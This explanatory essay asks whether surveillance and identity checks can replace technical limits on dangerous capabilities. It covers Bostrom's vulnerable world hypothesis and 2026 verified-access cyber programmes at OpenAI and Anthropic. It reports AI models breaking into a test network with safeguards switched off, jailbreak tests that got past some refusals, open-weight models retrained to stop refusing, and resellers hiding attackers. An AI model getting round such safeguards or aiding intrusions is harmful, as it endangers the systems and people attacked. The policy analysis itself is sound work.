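# Can surveillance and identity checks replace technical control of a dangerous power that anyone can learn?

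## What the question asks

Societies limit dangerous capabilities in two broad ways. They can make a capability hard to get or use, as governments do with plutonium. Or they can leave it within reach but watch the people who use it, keep records of what they do, and ask for proof of identity before they start. The first way may be impossible when a capability is cheap and anyone can learn it, and the question is whether the second can then do the same job. The question comes up in biotechnology and computer security, and is most pressing at the moment in artificial intelligence (AI).

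The usual illustration is a thought experiment, "easy nukes". In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, went back to 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and changed one fact. In reality an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's version a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough, if someone arranges them the right way. (The physics is made up. No such arrangement works.)

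Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists are close to the same idea. Few will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he reaches President Roosevelt, and the government bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. It can't explain the ban in public, so physicists who have lost their jobs try to guess the secret. Some guess right, and a few of those show off by telling a colleague. Someone who opposes the ban publishes the idea on principle. Spies carry it abroad, where other scientists would have found it anyway. Bostrom explains in a footnote that when many people each have some independent chance of acting alone, the chance that at least one does so approaches certainty as their number grows. If 300 people know the secret and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that all 300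 stay silent is about 5 per cent.

Confiscation fails because the ingredients are everywhere. No government could do without metal. It could ban glass-making and seize window panes and batteries, probably after the loss of a few cities had changed public opinion. But broken glass would lie around the landscape for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries before the police came. Enforcing the ban would also require surveillance, through informants and continuous digital monitoring, as well as raids on private homes.

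The danger depends on someone wanting to destroy a city. Bostrom calls people who would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual"; a plainer name is the "undeterrable minority". Bostrom finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. That figure is a guess, but in a world of eight billion it would mean more than 8,000 people, who wouldn't need to know of each other. The story is the lead example for Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing or global governance became far stronger than they are.

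### Where a dangerous power sits

A dangerous power can come from a learned skill, a file, a service that a company runs, or a scarce material. Control depends on whether there is a chokepoint, a place that every user must pass through and where someone can apply a rule, such as a shop counter or a company's servers.

Real nuclear weapons can be controlled through their material, even though the knowledge of how to design them has largely spread. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls an interview in which the American bomb designer Ted Taylor spoke of a crude design so simple that he refused to describe it. Nielsen adds that a physicist who read the interview later worked it out. The design still required plutonium-oxide powder, which nobody knows an easy way to make and which states control under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Nielsen estimates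 that electricity equal to the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000, so energy isn't the obstacle. As far as anyone knows, no group other than a state has ever possessed a nuclear weapon.

A skill may have a chokepoint for a while, but it has none once it has spread. The government in Bostrom's story tries to use physics departments as a chokepoint, with poor results. A new technique in biology might be easier to control at first, because for a few years only experts in one type of laboratory could carry it out. Bostrom thinks closer screening of applicants to those laboratories could make a real difference during that time. Later the technique becomes easier, and people can carry it out elsewhere.

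A file has a chokepoint only until it is published, because until then its owner decides who gets it. After that, copying it costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can pass it on without the owner finding out.

Access to a service can be controlled through its provider for as long as people need the service. A society can sometimes choose to preserve that need. Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely monitored firms make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine. Customers could get the same DNA either way, but under his proposal they would have to request it from one of these firms.

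Many powers require several things at once. A bomb takes both skill and material, and controlling either would be enough if the other were useless without it. That is why the spread of Taylor's idea did not put bombs in private hands, and why easy nukes, which take common materials and a simple idea, are so hard to contain.

### The four levers

| Lever | Meaning | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical control | A measure that makes the dangerous act impossible or harder to do, whoever attempts it | Before the act, or at the moment of the attempt |
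| Mass surveillance | Routine monitoring of a whole population or user base, without prior suspicion of the individuals watched | During preparation and during the act |
| Traceability | The ability to link an act to the person who did it | After the act |
| Identity requirement | A rule that people must prove who they are before getting or using something | Before the act, at the point of access |

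The most important words in the first row are "whoever attempts it". A plutonium vault keeps out both a terrorist and a curious student, and nobody has to tell them apart. The other levers all depend on learning something about people.

An identity requirement, taken strictly, establishes only a name. Under a know-your-customer check, the supplier must verify the customer's identity and judge the risk of serving them. Somebody with a genuine passport and a clean record passes the identity requirement and may well pass the know-your-customer check, whatever they intend. The timings also overlap in practice. A name that a shop records before a sale becomes useful to the police after a crime, as do a camera's recordings, so one system can supply two or three levers.

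Traceability identifies culprits only after they act, so it can prevent harm only through deterrence, which works on people who expect punishment and mind getting caught. Interception means stopping an act that is already in preparation, which requires a warning and enough time to respond. Bostrom argues that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught, because the undeterrable minority would go ahead regardless. With pollution, by contrast, dangerous emissions build up slowly, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it is tolerable if a few of them get away with it.

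Surveillance and identity rules take away different things. Anonymity means acting without anyone being able to link the act to you. Pseudonymity means acting under a stable name that isn't openly tied to your legal identity, as a novelist with a pen name or a long-standing member of an online forum does. The forum's moderators can remember what the member did last year and ban the account without knowing the member's legal name. Privacy concerns what other people can see or know about you, whether or not they know your name. A patient has privacy with a doctor who knows who the patient is but keeps the diagnosis confidential. A masked speaker in a public square is anonymous but has very little privacy, since everybody hears the speech. So an identity requirement can end anonymity while the content of what people do stays unseen, and monitoring can cover everything they do without revealing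 who they are.

### What would count as a substitute

A substitute, here, is a measure that prevents the same harm when the technical limit is absent, at a cost people would accept.

How much a measure must prevent depends on the technology. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a full year of work. In the first, they produce a single bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, and the great majority of cities would probably escape destruction. In the second, they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from one release, and civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Policing that stopped nine such teams in ten might be good enough in the first case but would be close to worthless in the second. If a weapon is destructive enough and easy enough to make, Bostrom and van der Merwe argue in *How vulnerable is the world?*, even one person evading the surveillance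 network would be "completely unacceptable". If the guess of one in a million is right, about 8,000 people would each destroy a city, and a system that stops 99 per cent of them would still leave 80 cities in ruins.

Keeping out half of the dangerous people does not halve the danger, at least while nobody knows what the technology will be. Bostrom estimates that it reduces the risk by about 5 or 10 per cent. His reasoning is that a future invention might let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, and so on up to everyone, with each step about equally likely. The number of willing users needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing users lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty spans four powers of ten, the change averts disaster in 7 or 8 per cent of the possible cases. Bostrom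 was discussing attempts to change people's motives, but the same calculation applies to an identity check that turns away half of the would-be attackers.

The measure also has to work as well as the technical limit does in practice, and some limits work much better than others. Control of fissile material has an almost perfect record against private groups. A software safeguard may fail much more often, so a substitute for it would not need to be as effective.

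Surveillance and identity checks cost money, reduce privacy and lead to mistakes against innocent people, and the public's willingness to accept these drawbacks can change. Bostrom and van der Merwe expect resistance to very intrusive monitoring to weaken after a few major cities have been destroyed. The same measure could therefore be unacceptable in a calm year and acceptable after a catastrophe.

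A complement, by contrast, works only alongside a technical limit. US institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the staff who will have access to them, and federal agencies vet those staff too. The vetting works because the pathogens are kept in locked laboratories. If anyone could make the same organisms at home, vetting would cover only the people who still chose to work in a laboratory. Bostrom sees a similar weakness in the existing rules, which focus on biological samples even though the concern is increasingly about information and technology.

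### Two examples

With easy nukes, the power comes from a simple skill and materials that every household owns, so there is no chokepoint where identity checks would be effective. A government could require identification from everyone who buys glass or batteries, which means everyone, and it would still miss the glass already in people's windows. Traceability might deter an extortionist, who wants to live to spend the money, but not a bomber who is willing to die. Mass surveillance needs no chokepoint, since it can follow people instead of parts. To pass the test, it would have to detect someone assembling the device in a kitchen soon enough for the police to get there, in nearly every case and in every country, and people would have to accept being watched in their kitchens.

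AI models that can break into computer networks already exist. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result shows what the models can do without the technical control that limits ordinary customers.

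OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra as a hosted model, which means it runs on OpenAI's computers and users reach it through an account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates its cyber ability as "Critical". If it has suitable tools and access, the model can discover flaws that nobody knew about in many strongly defended systems and write working attacks on them, and nobody has to direct it step by step. OpenAI can apply every kind of control in one place, its own servers. The technical control is the model's training to refuse. In tests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the refusals, a far higher failure rate than that of the plutonium vault.

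OpenAI also assesses the user. For accounts it considers higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests and the monitoring takes in more context. The strictness of the technical control therefore depends on information about the user. This can work on a pseudonymous account, because the company needs a history of behaviour and not necessarily a legal name. Tracing an attack back to a person requires more, since the account has to belong to whoever was really using it. Here the monitoring and risk ratings complement the technical control, because they act through the same servers that enforce the refusals.

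If the same ability came as an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's knowledge, the maker could not suspend accounts or read conversations. The model would come with its refusals, but anyone with the files could train it to stop refusing. An identity check at the download page would cover the first recipients but not the people they gave copies to. The controls a company applies at its own servers would have to be applied elsewhere, such as on the computers that run the model, on the network under attack, or across the population at large.

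Attackers already use less capable open models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that criminals and others are combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to AI services, so the name on a hosted model's account may not be the attacker's. These attacks are well short of what AISI saw. According to the agency, they exploit no new weaknesses, and the tools give a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach, though they do make attacks faster and cheaper. The attacks are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them on their own networks without watching the public or knowing who is behind them. The agency warns that attacks may become harder to detect if the makers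 of the next tools prioritise stealth.

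## The case for watching everyone

When a dangerous power has no chokepoint, a society can still watch people instead of things. Bostrom's 2019 paper contains the best-known argument that it might have to watch all of them. The argument has five steps:

1. Some future technology may be both easy to use and devastating.
2. Once the idea is out, nobody can take it back, and the materials may be too common to control.
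3. A small share of people would use the technology whatever the punishment.
4. The only general protection is therefore to intercept these people while they are still preparing.
5. Since nobody knows beforehand who they are, interception requires monitoring almost everybody.

### A technology that is easy and devastating

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

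The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that drawing it would almost certainly be devastating unless the world had already left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. The world also has no reliable way to solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, and human motives vary widely enough to include the minority who can't be deterred. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of humanity.

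The case for watching everyone rests on technologies that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. Such a technology can be extremely easy to use and moderately harmful, or moderately easy to use and extremely harmful. Other dangers in the paper come from governments, such as a weapon that gives a large advantage to whichever state strikes first. Watching citizens does little about those, and Bostrom thinks it might even make them worse.

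The economist Robin Hanson doubts that ever smaller groups are becoming able to do ever more damage. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that people in the technology industry often warn of this trend, citing guns, germs, planes and computer hacking, but says he had yet to see a data series that shows it for any of them. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons through history. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

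This evidence covers only what people have already invented, but the hypothesis is about everything they might invent, so one exception would refute it. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants would never have seen a fire and, until they worked out the chemistry, would have little reason to expect one. But a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the grains alight, and magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. The fire might then spread across the planet, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations.

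Nielsen concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it is about all possible technologies. That gives some support to another of Hanson's worries, which he takes from the legal saying "bad cases make bad law". Anyone who cites an extreme and unlikely scenario in favour of more government power should also consider the extreme and unlikely scenarios against it, and the two sets are very hard to weigh against each other. On hacking, at least, the evidence has changed since Hanson wrote. The models that AISI tested in 2026 broke into a hardened simulated network without human help, though no defenders were trying to stop them. That still suggests one person might be able to do much more if the safeguards were off, but a compromised company network is far less severe than the death of 15 per cent of humanity.

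### Knowledge that nobody can take back

The easy-nukes story shows how a secret might leak, and Bostrom's notes add some discouraging real history. Most national secrecy rules exist to protect military secrets or spare officials embarrassment, not to contain scientific ideas. A 1951 US law lets defence agencies order inventors to keep their inventions secret, but it doesn't apply to inventors who never ask for a patent. In the 1970s and 1980s, US agencies tried and failed to block the publication and use of strong encryption. When scientists argued over whether to publish certain experiments on bird flu, the argument probably drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Bostrom admits that this record is biased, since successfully kept secrets might not appear in it.

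Critics reply that a society has options other than secrecy and surveillance. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, objects that the urn makes invention look like pure luck. His *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which others, so that they can find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. An online essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, argues for antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could reduce the harm from a bioterrorist's weapon, and faster research in many fields makes it more likely that one of them will be ready in time.

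But discovering an antidote isn't enough, because an attacker has to release a pathogen only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people before that happens. Bostrom also defines a black ball as a technology that devastates civilisation by default, so one that existing protections can handle doesn't count. This defence is sound, but it means surveillance is necessary only for dangers that have no affordable protection in time, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

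### The undeterrable minority

Bostrom expects attackers because people vary so much. However immoral or self-defeating an act is, some small fraction of humanity would choose it, out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. That fraction would probably grow after the first attack, because everybody would then have the idea. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, and al-Qaeda have already sought nuclear and biological weapons.

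Catherine Brewer's *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022) argues that this lumps together people who need different treatment. Some would use mass destruction to get something, and others want it for its own sake. Governments can sometimes bargain with the first group but not with the second, which includes doomsday cults. People in the second group are much rarer, though, and probably less competent and less well connected. Brewer also points out that doing terrible harm already looks fairly feasible and that some people want to do it, yet it hasn't happened. Either it is harder than it looks, or the people who want it are less able than we fear, or existing prevention works better than we think.

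This is a good objection to Bostrom's guess of one attacker per million, less so to the argument. Competence matters less and less as a technology gets easier, and the number of attackers doesn't have to be large. The arithmetic is simple:

successful attackers = population × share who would attack × share of attackers who get through

Bostrom's guess implies 8,000 attackers. A system that stops 99.9 per cent of them would let 8 through on average, and its chance of stopping them all would be about 1 in 3,000. If the true share is one in a hundred million, there are only 80 attackers, and the same system has a 92 per cent chance of stopping every one. So it matters a great deal whether Brewer's doubts reduce the estimated number of attackers by half or by a factor of a hundred. But even an 8 per cent chance that someone gets through would be an appalling risk if a single success could kill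 billions.

A system must also be more reliable if one person can do more harm. The table shows what share of the 8,000 attackers it would have to stop to keep deaths below 1.2 billion, which is 15 per cent of eight billion, if each attacker tries once and no two attacks kill the same people.

| Deaths each attacker can cause | Successful attacks needed for devastation | Share of attackers to stop |
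|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | Just over 85% |
| 10 million | 120 | Just over 98.5% |
| 100 million | 12 | Just over 99.85% |
| 1.2 billion or more | 1 | All of them |

The first row describes a failure, since stopping 85 per cent would still leave over a billion people dead. In the last row, a system could miss only about one attacker in 800,000 if it were to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000. Even that figure assumes that misses are independent of each other. But a trick that gets past the system once can work again, and attackers could share it.

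### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom rules out secrecy, control of materials and deterrence as general solutions. That leaves interception, which means monitoring citizens closely enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an attack. Whether this is possible depends on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether it looks different from permitted activities. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of today's technology could already handle a considerable part of the range of possible scenarios.

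To show what intensive monitoring could involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an 18th-century prison design in which a guard could observe any inmate at any moment. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of how people could use such a system.

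If a program found something suspicious, it would pass the feed to a monitoring station, where an official would watch and listen. The official could ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Most cases would end at this stage, and the police would arrest only people who ignored repeated warnings. People could take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which would include most buildings and vehicles. Encryption wouldn't hide anything, because the cameras would record whatever the wearer typed or read on a screen.

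The design includes some protection for privacy. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other programs and people watch the officials for abuse. In one variant, the system sends an anonymised clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least ten of those citizens vote for further investigation. In the terms of the previous section, people would keep some anonymity but have almost no privacy from the machines.

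Bostrom calculates that the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of its economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year, or 38 cents per person per day. The $140 is a threshold that he thinks falling prices may soon reach, not a budget for cameras, data centres, officials and police. He adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, because nearly eliminating many kinds of crime would cut spending on police, courts and prisons. This holds only if the system "works as advertised".

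Bostrom also mentions cheaper and cruder measures. A government could make only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. It could lock up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. These measures would spare most of the population, but they would do nothing about an attacker who isn't on the list, which is the problem universal monitoring was supposed to solve.

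### When the system would have to exist

Bostrom thinks it could be too late to start building the system once a black ball appears. A reliable worldwide system would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support, and in the worst case the authorities would have only days or hours of warning. For example, a laboratory might publish a paper, and a week later a blogger looking for readers might explain how anyone could turn the result into a weapon.

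Even a clear warning may not lead to action. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could happen at any time, yet after decades of effort they had agreed on only limited disarmament. People might also be able to plausibly deny a new danger, or governments might be unable to explain it in public without revealing how to cause it.

As a compromise, Bostrom suggests building the surveillance capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He accepts that this standby system would make oppression more likely, and calls it "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government would only have to turn it on. But he argues that a careful system built in calm times might still be safer than one rushed into place by frightened people in a crisis. The plan also has a practical weakness, because somebody must know when to switch the system on. A blog post would give them a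 signal, but an inventor who works alone and tells no one would face only whatever monitoring was already running.

The system would also have to work everywhere. Bostrom writes that where a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state" lacked the means of controlling its citizens or some equally reliable safeguard, even if that state was well governed and had refused because its constitution protects privacy. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's population stays outside the system, about 80 of the 8,000 attackers live there unwatched, and others could move there. Those 80 are ten times as many as would slip through a system that is 99.9 per cent effective everywhere else.

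For this reason Bostrom pairs surveillance with global governance strong enough to make every state take part. For the purposes of his hypothesis, he notes, one superpower dominant enough to impose the system on everyone else in an emergency would suffice. Border controls might give a country some protection against a bulky bomb built abroad, but much less against an epidemic. Worldwide coverage is therefore most needed for the same weapons that require surveillance to be almost perfectly reliable.

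### Whether watching people creates attackers

Ćirković argues that oppression is one of the things that increase the number of attackers, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is an astrophysicist who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the undeterrable minority. Surveillance that gradually became totalitarian would then produce more attackers, who would seem to justify still more surveillance.

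His evidence is a novel and the scholarly literature on totalitarian movements. He has no data on how many would-be mass killers started out as victims of a repressive state, so the size of the effect is unknown. If a system stops 99.9 per cent of 8,000 attackers, 8 get through. If resentment of the system doubles the number of attackers, 16 get through, which is still far fewer than 8,000. Resentment would have to multiply the attackers a thousandfold to cancel the benefit. But if a system stops only half of them, doubling their number is enough to cancel it. The objection is therefore much stronger against the mediocre system that a government might actually build than against the near-perfect one that Bostrom imagines.

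Brewer adds that a determined attacker could apply for a job inside the surveillance system. The better the system blocked other ways of doing harm, the more attractive that job would become. A government that trusted the system might also neglect its other defences.

### What Bostrom leaves open

Many readers have taken the paper as a proposal to build the panopticon. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attributes to Bostrom the view that even a small probability that the hypothesis is true requires continuous surveillance of everyone on Earth. This reading arises partly because the paper's opening summary states that a general ability to deal with such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and the qualifications come later.

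Bostrom qualifies the argument substantially, however. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it's false. He offers "no judgment" on whether the arguments for more surveillance and global governance outweigh those against, and he openly says almost nothing about the drawbacks, because he considers them well known. He concludes that the hypothesis gives the world one additional reason to strengthen these powers, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The reason also applies only to a power to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns, so it doesn't support a government that wants cameras to catch shoplifters or dissidents.

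In *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, an interview published in February 2026, Gulan Media asked Bostrom whether the world is already vulnerable in this sense. He answered that AI and biotechnology are "still at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilisation. That is no reason to switch on a panopticon now, but the margin isn't comfortable if building one takes many years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of what very rapid AI-driven progress might bring, lists AI surveillance and lie detection among the tools that could help rulers make their own views permanent, but notes that the same tools could expose bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup. Nielsen would like to see research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He thinks efforts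 to make AI safe work only if well-meaning people build the AI, whereas surveillance could also stop people who are not well-meaning. He does not yet have a design for such a system.

Bostrom's practical suggestions are much more modest than his thought experiment. He would start with the fields where a black ball seems most likely. For biotechnology, his main example, he suggests tracking key materials and equipment, monitoring scientists inside laboratories, running more background checks on staff, and tightening the know-your-customer rules for suppliers. He warns that such measures cover only some of the possible dangers and may not work for long.

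## The case for checking who the user is

When people can get a dangerous power only through a supplier, nobody needs to watch the whole population. The supplier can ask customers who they are, give trusted ones more access than it gives strangers, and keep checking what they do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both began doing this for their models' hacking abilities, so the approach can now be judged in practice.

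### Why defenders want the same tools

A programmer who wants to repair a security flaw has to find it first, and often has to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to show that the danger is real. An attacker needs the same exploit. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who plans to fix the code or someone who plans to break into a system that runs it. A rule based only on the wording of the request has to refuse both people or help both.

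According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the models it offers to the general public block most cyber work but still help with writing secure code. The block relies partly on classifiers, which are programs that sort messages or actions into allowed and suspicious.

Van de Meer (2026), a security researcher, describes in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* a session in which a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5.5 partway through an answer and an older, weaker model took over. Van de Meer had no offensive purpose. The same thing had happened a few times while van de Meer was looking for an ordinary bug in an operating system. The classifiers check everything that goes into the model, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can set them off. Van de Meer still thinks the block is right, and would have worried more if there were none.

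Blocking defenders does harm, because they find many flaws when they have the tools. Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest family of models for hacking. By July these partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more, and more than 33,000 flaws have been rated critical or high severity. The numbers come from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and the company thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. They show that access helps defenders a lot, but they don't measure how much the same access would have helped attackers.

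The proposed solution is to look at the person as well as the request. OpenAI also argues that defenders should get strong tools first, because many models with hacking skills will soon be widely available, some of them open-weight. Anthropic had another reason for choosing users, which was to make up for a technical control that didn't exist yet. When it expanded Glasswing earlier in the year, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber skills. Both companies also have a commercial interest in checking users, because it supports selling more of what they would otherwise have to block.

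### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older verification scheme. The combined program has three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the rules for each.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
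| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

An administrator applies once for the whole organisation, and independent researchers apply for themselves. Each applicant describes their security work, shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number.

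**Evidence.** Applicants for Red Team Access must prove much more than their identity. An established testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or public credit for a flaw it recently discovered. A smaller firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews.

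Once a user is approved, the classifiers block less of the work that the user's tier covers. Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and anything the user openly describes as malicious. The safeguards on biology don't change. Approved users may still be refused permitted work because the classifiers make mistakes.

Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, and human reviewers check what its automated systems flag. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) says specialists accept this closer surveillance in return for models without filters.

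Some customers get the access without the usual surveillance. An organisation already exempt from data retention can use the programme internally without Anthropic storing its data, though Anthropic is working on a replacement for this arrangement. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that entered public testing on 24 November. It helps these customers detect misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud storage. This protects business secrets, but it also gives the customer a larger role in monitoring its own staff.

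Anthropic can narrow or end a member's access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its September 2026 email to a successful applicant, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, limits the relaxed safeguards to the uses described in the application, so Anthropic can compare what the member does with those uses.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for current models.

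Much of the rulebook concerns account security, which matters because verifying a person's identity is useless if somebody else can use their account. Members need multi-factor login, and those in the two higher tiers must also run background checks and use devices that the organisation controls. API keys, the long passwords that let software use the model, currently expire after seven days in Defense Access, and from 15 December that tier will stop accepting them. Members also can't let their customers give the model instructions directly.

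### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme on 5 February 2026 as a pilot for GPT-5.3-Codex. Verified users met fewer restrictions, and researchers who needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. Willison (2026) notes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that individuals verified themselves with a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that in April OpenAI was expanding the programme, with the aim of reaching thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

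OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how vetting users changes what a model will do for them. When an ordinary user asked for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites, GPT-5.5 refused. For a verified user, it wrote the exploit and the instructions, but it refused to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, prepared the attack and used it to break into a test service.

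In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes the best published measurement of how much each tier unlocks. OpenAI made a test set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits, and counted how often each model complied.

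| Access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

In this test, proving their identity got Blue users almost no extra help, because Blue removes the filters around the model but not the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. The large change came only with Red, whose customers get a model with different training. The test covers only advanced requests, the most dangerous part of the range, so it is weak evidence about the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant for.

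The programme has since become stricter for the strongest models. In August OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations. It now says individuals can't apply for Red, though a few may have it as an exception. Blue gives them fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from the more powerful GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. Individuals also need hardware security keys, small physical devices that confirm a login.

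Even Red customers need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI first released it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set for a test. Even the most trusted customers are therefore still subject to some technical control.

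In May, OpenAI expected access to broaden as verification and monitoring improved. That has happened for its weaker models, but the company wants to know more about customers using its newest ones than it did in February.

### How much of the technical limit this replaces

In these programmes, identity checks and monitoring replace part of a technical limit. Two people can send the same request to the same company, and one gets a refusal while the other gets a working exploit. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a version of its public model, Fable 5, without some of the safeguards. The companies largely restrict what a model is permitted to do for each user. OpenAI, for example, intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more skilled.

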